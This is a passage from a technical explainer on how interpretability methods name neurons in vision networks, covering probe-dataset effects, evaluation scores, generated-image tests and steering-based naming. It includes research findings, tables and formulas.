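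Pooling the two collections would make things worse by hiding the disagreement from the researcher. If the masks stayed the same, "blind" would score 0.125 and "fence" 0.118, so the procedure would return "blind". A better name could score much higher. If someone labelled 1,000,000 pixels across both collections as "horizontal slats", and the masks covered 900,000 of them, that name would score 0.82.

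### Resampled, noisy and doctored images

Names can change even when the new images come from the same collection. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples from one probe dataset. Each sample was as large as the original dataset but drawn with replacement, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They named the units again with each sample, using both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words without labelled pixels.

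| Classifier | Network Dissection: share of runs giving the commonest name | Names needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs giving the commonest name | Names needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 | 53.7% | 5.6 |

In ConvNeXt-Base, the most common name Network Dissection gave each unit appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs on average. Some of these changes may be between near-synonyms, which the count treats as different names. But resampling can't add a kind of image that the collection lacks, so the table probably understates how much names would change with a new collection. The score also measures stability rather than accuracy, so a method that called every unit "object" would score 100%.

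Yan and colleagues also worked out how far a measured score can stray from its true value. With $|C|$ candidate names, the errors for accuracy, precision, recall and IoU all stay, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, within about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images that count towards the score. For accuracy, every image counts. For recall, only images that show the concept do. With 1,000 candidate names and 95% confidence, 10,000 images give an error of at most 0.023, which is fine. But if a concept appears in only ten of those images, the limit for its recall is 0.73, which is nearly useless. This is a worst-case limit and real errors are usually smaller, but a large collection can clearly be a tiny one as far as a rare concept is concerned.

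Srivastava and colleagues kept the same images but added random noise to them. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the pictures looked unchanged. The researchers tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a method that writes free-form descriptions, on the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier.

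| Noise (standard deviation) | Units renamed, Network Dissection | Units renamed, MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 28% is for MILAN. Network Dissection's names changed much less often, though the two columns use different standards. Any new word counted as a change for Network Dissection, while a MILAN description counted as changed only if its similarity score fell below a threshold, which the researchers had calibrated by reading 500 pairs of descriptions. Network Dissection's names were more stable in earlier layers, and at a noise level of 0.02, no unit in the third block of layers changed its name.

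Deliberate changes to the images had a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues computed small pixel changes for each image they altered, lowering the unit's activation on regions labeled with its current name and raising it on regions labeled with a name they chose. To change unit 191's name from "bus" to "bed" under Network Dissection, they altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images and changed no pixel by more than 3 steps out of 255. The new name scored 0.17, which would look like a good match in the ADE20k results above.

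Altering fewer than 10% of the images by up to 4 steps changed the names of about 96% of the units tested in the last two VGG-16 blocks. Forcing a particular name was harder, and worked for 57% of units in the last block with changes of up to 6 steps. Names for colours and textures were harder to change than names for objects and scenes. Checking the network's accuracy on the altered images would not have revealed the changes, because accuracy fell by less than 2% in the test where it was measured.

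The attack requires access to the network's internals, which a developer has but an outsider may not. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to skin colour, using probe images supplied by the developer. A developer with something to hide could doctor those images, so the auditor would do better to collect at least some independently.

### Where the words come from

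The available words can change a unit's name as much as the test images can. Bai and colleagues used Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and their own Describe-and-Dissect to name the same units. For one unit, the four methods produced "blinds", "grid", "red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns".

Network Dissection can only use labels that someone has marked in the probe images, so it labeled the slat unit "blind" or "fence".

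CLIP-Dissect removes the need for marked pixels. The researcher supplies any list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and the image-text model CLIP scores how well each word fits each probe image. The method then names the unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. The list is much longer, but the name must still come from it, and the method ignores where in the image the unit is active. It also depends on CLIP's associations between pictures and words, some of which are loose. Yan and colleagues found that it tended to produce abstract names, including "fostering" and "bibliographic" for units in an image classifier.

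MILAN has no list. Its makers trained a captioning model on descriptions that people had written for 20,000 units. For a new unit, the model receives the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for a description $c$ that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid E) - \log p(c)$$

where $E$ is the set of images. The second term penalises descriptions that people would give to almost any unit. The weak point is the training data. Each unit has three human descriptions, and Bai and colleagues found that these often disagreed. When they used the descriptions to grade naming methods on ResNet-152, calling every unit "depictions" beat MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. A captioner trained on such material will probably pick up its vagueness, and may do badly on networks unlike the ones it learned from.

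Describe-and-Dissect uses general AI models and needs no training of its own. It adds close-up crops of the active regions to the probe images. A captioning model then describes the images and crops that activate the unit most, and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, condenses the captions into five candidate names. An image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The method picks a name based on how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how much they resemble the original images.

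The resulting names are fluent, but some of their wording seems to reflect the prompt more than the network. The GPT-3.5 prompt includes two worked examples, one with the answer "red-themed scenes". Of 14 names that Bai and colleagues show for early layers of ResNet-50, half contain "-themed", including "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". Many of those units may still respond to colour.

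Describe-and-Dissect labeled 41.65% of the units in one layer of a ResNet-50 "fishing", though the model classifies satellite images into ten types of land cover. When Bai and colleagues removed all of these units, accuracy stayed exactly the same in every class. The probe dataset mixed satellite images with everyday photographs, so perhaps these units hardly activate on satellite images and got their name from photographs unrelated to the model's task.

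### Do newer methods settle the name?

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) confirms that fixed lists often lack the best word. The method starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and uses a language model to suggest alternatives. An image generator draws each suggestion, a program measures how strongly the pictures activate the unit, and the scores are fed back to the language model before it tries again. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, a new name had scored higher than any on the original list for 25% of units on average. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

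A name wins these comparisons when the pictures generated from it activate the unit most, but it may not describe everything the unit does. The search can find only one meaning of a polysemantic unit. It can also fail when the starting words are too far from the unit's meaning, as happened with a unit that responds to graduation clothes.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared LINE with three other methods, and the ranking depended on the test. On four ResNet classifiers, Describe-and-Dissect did worst on average when they tested whether pictures generated from the name activate the unit more than control images do. It did best, just ahead of LINE, when they tested how well the name tracks the unit's activations across a set of real images. People had also preferred Describe-and-Dissect's names in an earlier comparison. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its poor result on the first test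 to cropping, which can leave the captioner with an unrecognisable fragment and lead to names as broad as "various perched creatures". Bai and colleagues had added the crops to keep irrelevant background out of the captions, and they show cases where this helps. Cropping therefore seems to improve the names of some units and worsen those of others.

### Getting a more reliable name

The simplest precaution is to name each unit with several probe datasets and keep the results separate. If a unit is labeled "car" with both ADE20k and Pascal, the name has passed one test. When the labels differ, such as "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other, a researcher can look for what the two sets of images share. Agreement still proves little when the datasets lack the same kinds of images. For example, the slat unit would be labeled "blind" with either of two indoor datasets.

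Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probe images, with the network's original predictions as the target, and measuring how often the new predictions match the original ones. Agreement was 63.7% for Pascal and 75.7% for ADE20k, so neither closely matches the scene classifier's training data. Agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with images from its own collection.

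Images like the training data seldom come with labelled regions, and they repeat the training data's coincidences. Yan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a chest X-ray model with a unit named "lung opacity" that really responds to markings used by particular hospitals. Probe images like the training data would probably hide the mistake, just as photographs that always show sled dogs on snow would hide whether a unit responds to the dogs or the snow. Images like the training data are good for learning what a unit does in normal use, but researchers need unusual images to choose between rival names.

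A researcher can also report several names instead of one. Yan and colleagues build a set by adding the most common names from their 100 runs until the set covers at least 95 runs. They prove a lower limit on the chance that this set contains the best name, but only if that name is on the original list and is better than the others by a clear margin. For the slat unit, the set might contain "blind" and "shelf" but not "slats".

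A method can also leave a unit unnamed. Network Dissection does this when the best score falls below 0.04, but that cut-off is low enough to allow "tent" at 0.042 for a unit that scores 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal. Raising it to 0.1 would remove more than four-fifths of the ADE20k names in Ramaswamy and colleagues' list, including some that the Pascal results confirm, such as "snow" and "boat". Methods that write free descriptions tend to hide the lack of a clear theme, because they can always produce something vague. Describe-and-Dissect, for example, returned "patterned items" for one such unit.

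## Scores that cannot tell an exact name from a broad one

Researchers use scores to choose between candidate names for a unit, but many of the scores in use are as high for a name that is far too broad or far too narrow as for the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by fitting 19 published evaluation methods into one framework and testing 18 scores within it.

The framework uses two lists. The first, $a$, holds the unit's activation on each of the $n$ inputs in the probe dataset. The second, $c$, holds a label for each input, which is 1 if the input shows the named concept and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a function $s(a, c)$. Some methods ask online workers about the top images, and others ask a language model to predict a neuron's activations from its description. These methods differ mainly in where the labels come from and which function they use, so the researchers could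 keep the lists fixed and change only the function.

### Six pictures and four names

This example reuses the six animal pictures in the order dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo, so $a$ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The table adds each name's labels and a fourth name, "cat".

| Name | Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
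| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Here and below, precision and recall again have the opposite names to those in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper.

"Pet" and "animal" have the same precision, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" have the same recall. "Cat" has perfect recall even though two of the three activating pictures show dogs. "Pet" scores highest on both F1 and IoU.

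Precision is popular because researchers need labels only for the inputs that activate the unit, not for the rest of the collection. When they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the name fits, they are measuring precision or something close to it. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014, and later researchers did much the same to evaluate Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

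### Two ways to damage the labels

If a name is correct, damaging its labels should lower its score. In the *missing labels test*, each label survives with probability one half:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This imitates a name that is too narrow, as if "dog" covered only half of all dogs. The *extra labels test* imitates a name that is too broad. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs show the concept, then

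$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } \frac{m}{n-m} \text{ if } c_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

There are $n - m$ inputs without the concept, so on average $m$ of them get a false label and the number of labels doubles.

Oikarinen and colleagues scaled every score from 0 to 1 and counted only drops larger than 0.001. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90% of units in both tests. They used simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly and real units from eight settings, including image classifiers, a model of bird features and two versions of the language model GPT-2. In six of these settings they knew the right names in advance, because training had tied each unit to a class, a concept or a word.

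The table shows how often some of the scores fell for the real units, averaged over the eight settings.

| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with false labels added | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
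| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen input that activates the unit has a higher label than a randomly chosen input that doesn't, with ties counting as half. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the label minus its average on the rest. AUPRC summarises how precision and recall trade off as a threshold moves. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between activations and labels, and cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.

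Adding false labels cannot lower precision, and it never did when the researchers tried it. A false label raises precision if the input activates the unit and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Recall does not reliably fall when labels are missing. Deleting labels at random doesn't change the expected share of labelled inputs that activate the unit, so whether recall rises or falls is mostly luck.

How much this matters depends on which names are being compared. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored every pairing of unit and name for the output units of an ImageNet classifier and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. With 1,000 class names and nothing broader, precision scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. When they added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit, precision fell to 0.08, while F1 fell only to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. Someone who tested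 precision only on names that never overlap could easily conclude that it works.

Across ten comparisons of this kind, correlation did best on average (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Oikarinen and colleagues think F1 did worse because it needs a threshold, which discards information about how strongly the unit activates. Nearly all the units tested were output units or others with known names, and hidden units may behave differently.

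### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Accuracy and AUC work reasonably well for common concepts, but most concepts are rare. Suppose a probe dataset has 100,000 photographs, 100 of which show a lighthouse, and a unit activates only for those 100. The name "lighthouse" gets a perfect 1 on every score below. We can test the scores by deleting 50 of the labels or adding 100 false ones.

| Score | 50 labels missing | 100 false labels added |
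|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC with the roles swapped | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly moves because the unit and the labels still agree on the 99,800 or more photographs that have no label and don't activate the unit. AUC falls when labels are missing, but it barely changes when false labels are added, because they affect only 100 of the 99,900 photographs that don't activate the unit. If AUC instead compares the unit's activations on labelled and unlabelled photographs, it falls when false labels are added but barely changes when labels are missing. F1, IoU and correlation fall clearly in both cases, and would fall about as far if the concept were ten times rarer.

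The real units followed the same pattern. Adding false labels lowered AUC for only 30% of an ImageNet classifier's output units, where each class covers about 0.1% of the photographs. It lowered AUC every time in the model of bird features, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the photographs. Sparse autoencoders are a hard case for these scores because training pushes their features to activate rarely.

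This also helps explain why AlexNet's monarch unit had such high informedness despite its many false alarms. "Monarch" is much too narrow a name for that unit, and this kind of score often fails to detect names that are too narrow. Informedness is a rescaled version of what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse balanced accuracy, which fell for only 64% of units when half the labels were missing.

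A score that detects false labels on the full data can miss them on a small sample. Some well-known studies of language models measure correlation on a "top-and-random" sample, half of it inputs that activate the unit most and half drawn at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels and used 25 inputs of each kind, correlation fell for only 60% of real units, compared with 99.9% on the full data. If 1 input in 1,000 has a false label, a random draw of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including one. In the simulation with a concept that rare, the score fell 2.7% of the time.

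### Spurious names and units with several meanings

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real naming mistakes are names that are too broad or too narrow, rather than random labels. For example, if a unit responds to both cats and cars, the name "cat" is too narrow because it covers only part of what activates the unit. A polysemantic unit like this can still have an accurate description, such as "cat or car", because their framework treats any description as a concept as long as someone can label inputs with it.

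Spurious names count as too broad because, although all of a unit's top inputs show the named thing, other inputs that show it don't activate the unit. For example, sled dogs on grass don't activate a snow unit named "sled dog". Empty snowfields do activate it, so the name is also too narrow. A good scoring method would penalize the name for both errors.

The scores can distinguish "snow" from "sled dog" only if the probe dataset contains photographs that show one without the other. Otherwise the two names have identical label lists, and all 18 scores would rate them equally.

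Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether random labels were a fair substitute for real mistakes by repeating the tests with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each ImageNet class, they replaced the correct labels with those of the smallest broader category. Precision again never fell. F1 and correlation fell for more than 99% of units. AUC fell for 52% of units, up from 17% with random labels, but still failed the test. A real broader category can add far more labels than the random test does, which probably makes the mistake easier to detect.

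### What a passing score can miss

A sound score must pass both tests, but passing them isn't enough. Cosine similarity passes both and can still favor a broad name. In the six-picture example, it gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.71. Adding 1 to all of the unit's activations, so that $a$ = (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), changes the scores to 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal". The broad name now scores higher, even though the unit distinguishes pets from other animals as well as before and the next layer could cancel the added constant. When Oikarinen and colleagues made the same change to the units of the bird model, cosine similarity's success at picking out correct names dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the averages first.

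Even F1 does not always fall when a name is too narrow. On the output units of one scene classifier, it fell for only 57% of units when half the labels were missing. A very strict threshold could cause this. Suppose 100 photographs show a kitchen, and only five photographs, all of kitchens, pass the threshold. F1 is then 10/105, or 0.095. If half of the 100 labels are deleted at random, there is an even chance that at least three of the five keep theirs. With three, F1 rises to 6/55, or 0.109. The score therefore depends on the threshold, and a poor choice can make a name that is too narrow look better than the right one.

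Nobody knows the right name for a hidden unit, so in the two hidden-layer settings the researchers treated the name with the highest IoU as correct. This circularity may have favoured IoU and F1.

All of these scores also evaluate only descriptions of what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider descriptions of a unit's effects equally important, but say they may need different evaluation methods.

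### Asking people about more than the top images

As far as Oikarinen and colleagues knew in 2025, no study with human raters had used a score that passes both tests. Cost was the obstacle, because these scores need labels for the whole probe dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that labelling 50,000 photographs for one unit and one name costs about $600 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found a cheaper way to run such a study, and used correlation as their score.

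A small random sample doesn't solve the problem. If a concept appears in 1 of 1,000 photographs, about 84% of random samples of 180 contain no example of it. The researchers therefore favoured the photographs that matter most to the correlation. In the ideal scheme, the chance of drawing photograph $x_i$ is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i \, \bar{c}_i|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ are the activation and the label with their averages subtracted. The labels don't exist before the study, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, guesses them. The final scheme gives 80% of the weight to these guesses and 20% to uniform sampling, so that every photograph has some chance of selection even if SigLIP is wrong about it. To undo the bias, a photograph that is 50 times likelier to be drawn than under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of photographs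 needed about 13-fold.

The second problem was that raters made mistakes an estimated 23% of the time. For a rare concept, false examples can then far outnumber real ones. If raters erred at that rate on every photograph, a majority vote of three would still be wrong 13% of the time. In a set of 1,000 photographs with one real example, the vote would wrongly label more than 130 others as examples.

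Instead of taking a vote, the researchers computed the probability that the concept is present, $C$, given the ratings $R$:

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

Suppose the starting probability $P(C)$ is 5% and two of three raters say yes. The no cancels one yes, and the other yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. This raises the probability to only 15%, whereas a majority vote would record a definite yes. Three yeses would raise it to 66%. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP, but then the result combines human ratings with the model's estimate. This method cut the number of ratings needed per photograph about threefold.

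With both techniques, 180 photographs and three raters were enough for each pairing of unit and name. This cut the cost of a study of 1,000 pairings from about $90,000 to $2,160. The researchers also tested the techniques on ten ResNet-50 units for which they could compare the raters' answers with ImageNet's labels. The two techniques together did far better than either alone.

The main study used names from five methods, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA and Linear Explanations, for 100 units in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16. INVERT picks names from labelled data, and MAIA is an AI agent built on a large language model. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one concept. The table gives the average correlation over both networks.

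| Method | Starting probability of 5% | Starting probability from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| MAIA | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Linear Explanations ranked first both ways. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that it did so because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA focus on the strongest activations, which tended to make their names too specific. Their names also varied more in quality. In the earlier comparison, the raters who preferred Describe-and-Dissect's names saw only highly activating images, where a name that is too specific can look very good.

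The size of the lead is less certain. The study's version of Linear Explanations chooses names with SigLIP, so a starting probability from SigLIP may favour it. With the flat 5% starting probability, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was small and not statistically significant in either network. Some of the study's researchers also created Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, though Describe-and-Dissect did poorly.

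Even the best average correlation, 0.21, is low, since a name with that correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a unit's activations. Names for a few units scored much higher. The best name for one ViT-B/16 unit, which seems to activate only for ibexes and mountain goats, scored above 0.5. No single concept could score that high for some of the other units, such as a ResNet-50 unit that activates for both trains and invertebrates.

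## Testing names with new images and with interventions

If the probe photographs never show a sled dog without snow or snow without a sled dog, no score can distinguish the name "sled dog" from "snow", but a researcher can use an image generator to make pictures of one without the other. Several methods now test names this way. Researchers can also keep the pictures the same, change the unit's activation and observe the effect later in the network.

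### CoSy: drawing the name

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a name in three steps:

1. Put the name into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the name, and have the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw 50 pictures.
2. Record the unit's activation on each picture and on a set of control photographs, usually the validation images from the dataset that the network learned from. If the unit is a channel, average its map.
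3. Compare the two lists of activations.

With control activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and generated-picture activations $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the two scores are

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

AUC is the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph does, so a useless name scores about 0.5. MAD is the difference between the unit's average activation on the generated pictures and its average on the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation $s_a$ of the control activations.

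Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where the right names are known. The right names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. This was an easy check, because a random class name is usually very different from the right one. It doesn't show how well CoSy detects that a name is slightly wrong, such as "lamp" for a unit that responds only to lit lamps with fabric shades.

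The main comparison used 50 hidden units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC for names from three methods.

| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
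| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than guessing. It tends to produce abstract names such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for a generator to draw, so its low scores may partly reflect the generator's limits. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses names by maximising AUC on labelled photographs. CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on MAD in every network except ViT-B/16.

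Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of ResNet-18. Units there respond to simple patterns, but the methods often named them after objects.

Like recall, CoSy can give a high score to a name that is too narrow, because all its pictures are generated from that name.

### MAIA: revising a name by experiment

CoSy only grades a name that someone has already proposed. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an AI agent that also proposes and revises names. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to write short Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. Others generate a picture from a prompt, edit a picture, or report the unit's activation on a picture and the region responsible. After each round, MAIA updates its list of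 candidate names and writes the next experiment.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA's investigation of a unit whose top-activating photographs showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed three candidates that fit these photographs: facial expressions, chins and neckties. It then added a bow tie to a generated picture of a face, and the unit's activation rose. If the edit changed nothing else, neither the chin nor the expression can explain the rise. That leaves "neckties", widened to include bow ties. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA trying bow ties on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the wearer matters.

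"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" measures how often MAIA gets the name right by testing it on 85 artificial units, built from an object detector so that what each one responds to is known. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to one written by a human expert with the same tools in 53%.

Experts described real units better than MAIA or MILAN did. People read a description of a unit and tried to pick which of four sets of images strongly activated it. For ResNet-152 units, they were right 85% of the time with the experts' descriptions, 79% with MAIA's and 66% with MILAN's.

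MAIA sometimes stops too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any of the top photographs had, then gave the unit an overly specific name based on that picture alone. Its instructions may encourage this. They tell MAIA to update its candidates only when activations are higher than before, and they present "dogs running on the grass" as a better description than "dog". These instructions may also help explain why MAIA's names tended to be too specific in the human-rated study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues.

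Later researchers have kept the basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for newer models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds to label SAE features.

### A minimal pair: dogs and grass

The bow-tie edit produced a *minimal pair*, two pictures that differ in only one respect. Suppose a unit's top-activating photographs all show dogs on lawns. The labels "dog", "grass" and "dog on grass" all fit these photographs, but they imply different responses to new pictures.

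| Picture | "Dog" predicts | "Grass" predicts | "Dog on grass" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Active | Active | Active |
| Dog on sand | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Grass without a dog | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

More pictures of dogs on grass won't help, because all three names predict the same result. If the unit is active for the dog on sand, "grass" and "dog on grass" are wrong. If it is inactive, "dog" is wrong. If the unit is active for the empty lawn, "dog" and "dog on grass" are wrong, and if it is inactive, "grass" is wrong. Together, the two new pictures rule out at least two of the three names. If the unit is active for both, all three are wrong, and the obvious next guess is "dog or grass".

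Real activations come in degrees, which complicates this. Say the unit's activation is 5 for the dog on grass, 3 for the dog on sand and 2 for the empty lawn. With a threshold of 4 it looks like a "dog on grass" unit, with 2.5 like a "dog" unit, and with 1 like a "dog or grass" unit. A fourth picture, of empty sand, avoids the need for a threshold. The researcher can compute

$$I = a(\text{dog, grass}) - a(\text{dog, sand}) - a(\text{no dog, grass}) + a(\text{no dog, sand})$$

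If empty sand gives 0, then $I$ = 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. The dog and the grass each add to the activation separately, and combining them adds nothing more. A unit that activates only when both are present would have activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0, which gives $I$ = 5. One of Rott Shaham and colleagues' artificial units works this way, activating for grass only when there is a dog in the picture.

The pictures also have to show what the researcher asked for. "An empty lawn" is a safer prompt than "grass without a dog", because Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator MAIA used, sometimes included objects that the prompt excluded, as with "a flagpole without a flag". The editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so MAIA is instructed to replace objects instead of removing them. Swapping grass for sand may also change the light and the colours, so one pair of pictures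 isn't enough.

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a test like this on a classifier trained to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's final-layer units, often by generating images of all four breeds in different settings, and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a simple classifier using only those units and tested it on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds.

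| Units used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen by their MILAN names | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

MAIA achieved this without any data in which breed and background were unrelated. The conditions were probably favourable, though, because the network's training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MAIA's test pictures came from version 1.5. The two sets were likely more alike than generated pictures and real photographs usually are.

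Contrasting images can also help at the naming stage. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives them to the naming model along with the top-activating images, and reports more accurate candidate names, particularly where something misleading often appears with the right concept.

### Asking a language model what a feature looks like

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, kept the picture blank and changed the feature instead. They worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models in which a vision encoder turns a picture into activations at many positions and a language model reads these and answers questions. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder. To name feature $i$, they gave the model a plain white picture and changed the activations $h_j$ at every position $j$:

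$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then asked the language model what it saw and used its answer as the name. This method takes one run per feature and needs no collection of photographs.

For comparison, the same model named each feature from its five top-activating photographs, with heatmaps marking where the feature was active. A hybrid method combined those photographs with steering the feature. The AUC below comes from a test much like CoSy. The IoU measures the overlap between the feature's active regions and the regions where a segmentation program finds the named thing.

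| Source of the name | AUC, Gemma 3 | AUC, InternVL3 | IoU, Gemma 3 | IoU, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank picture | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Top five photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUC, although its IoU was slightly higher than the others'. Both scores measure what activates the feature, whereas a steering name describes what the feature makes the language model output. These can differ, so a steering name can score low and still describe the feature's effect correctly.

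The answers depended on the feature, since random directions of the same length and the directions of other features both gave much worse names. Names also improved as the language model describing the feature grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so some poor names are probably due to that model.

Steering avoids one common mistake. For one feature, the top photographs led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". Ferrando and colleagues looked for more cases among the 300 features with the largest IoU gap between the two methods. In each model, the heatmap method gave an animal name to 125 features that steering had described as background. (They report this as 47.7% for Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.)

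Those 300 features are extreme cases, and steering's count of zero follows from how the researchers defined the mistake, so the result is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. Hiding the inactive parts of each photograph instead of adding a heatmap is a simpler remedy than steering, and it reduced the count to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3.

### Neurons that may not deserve a name

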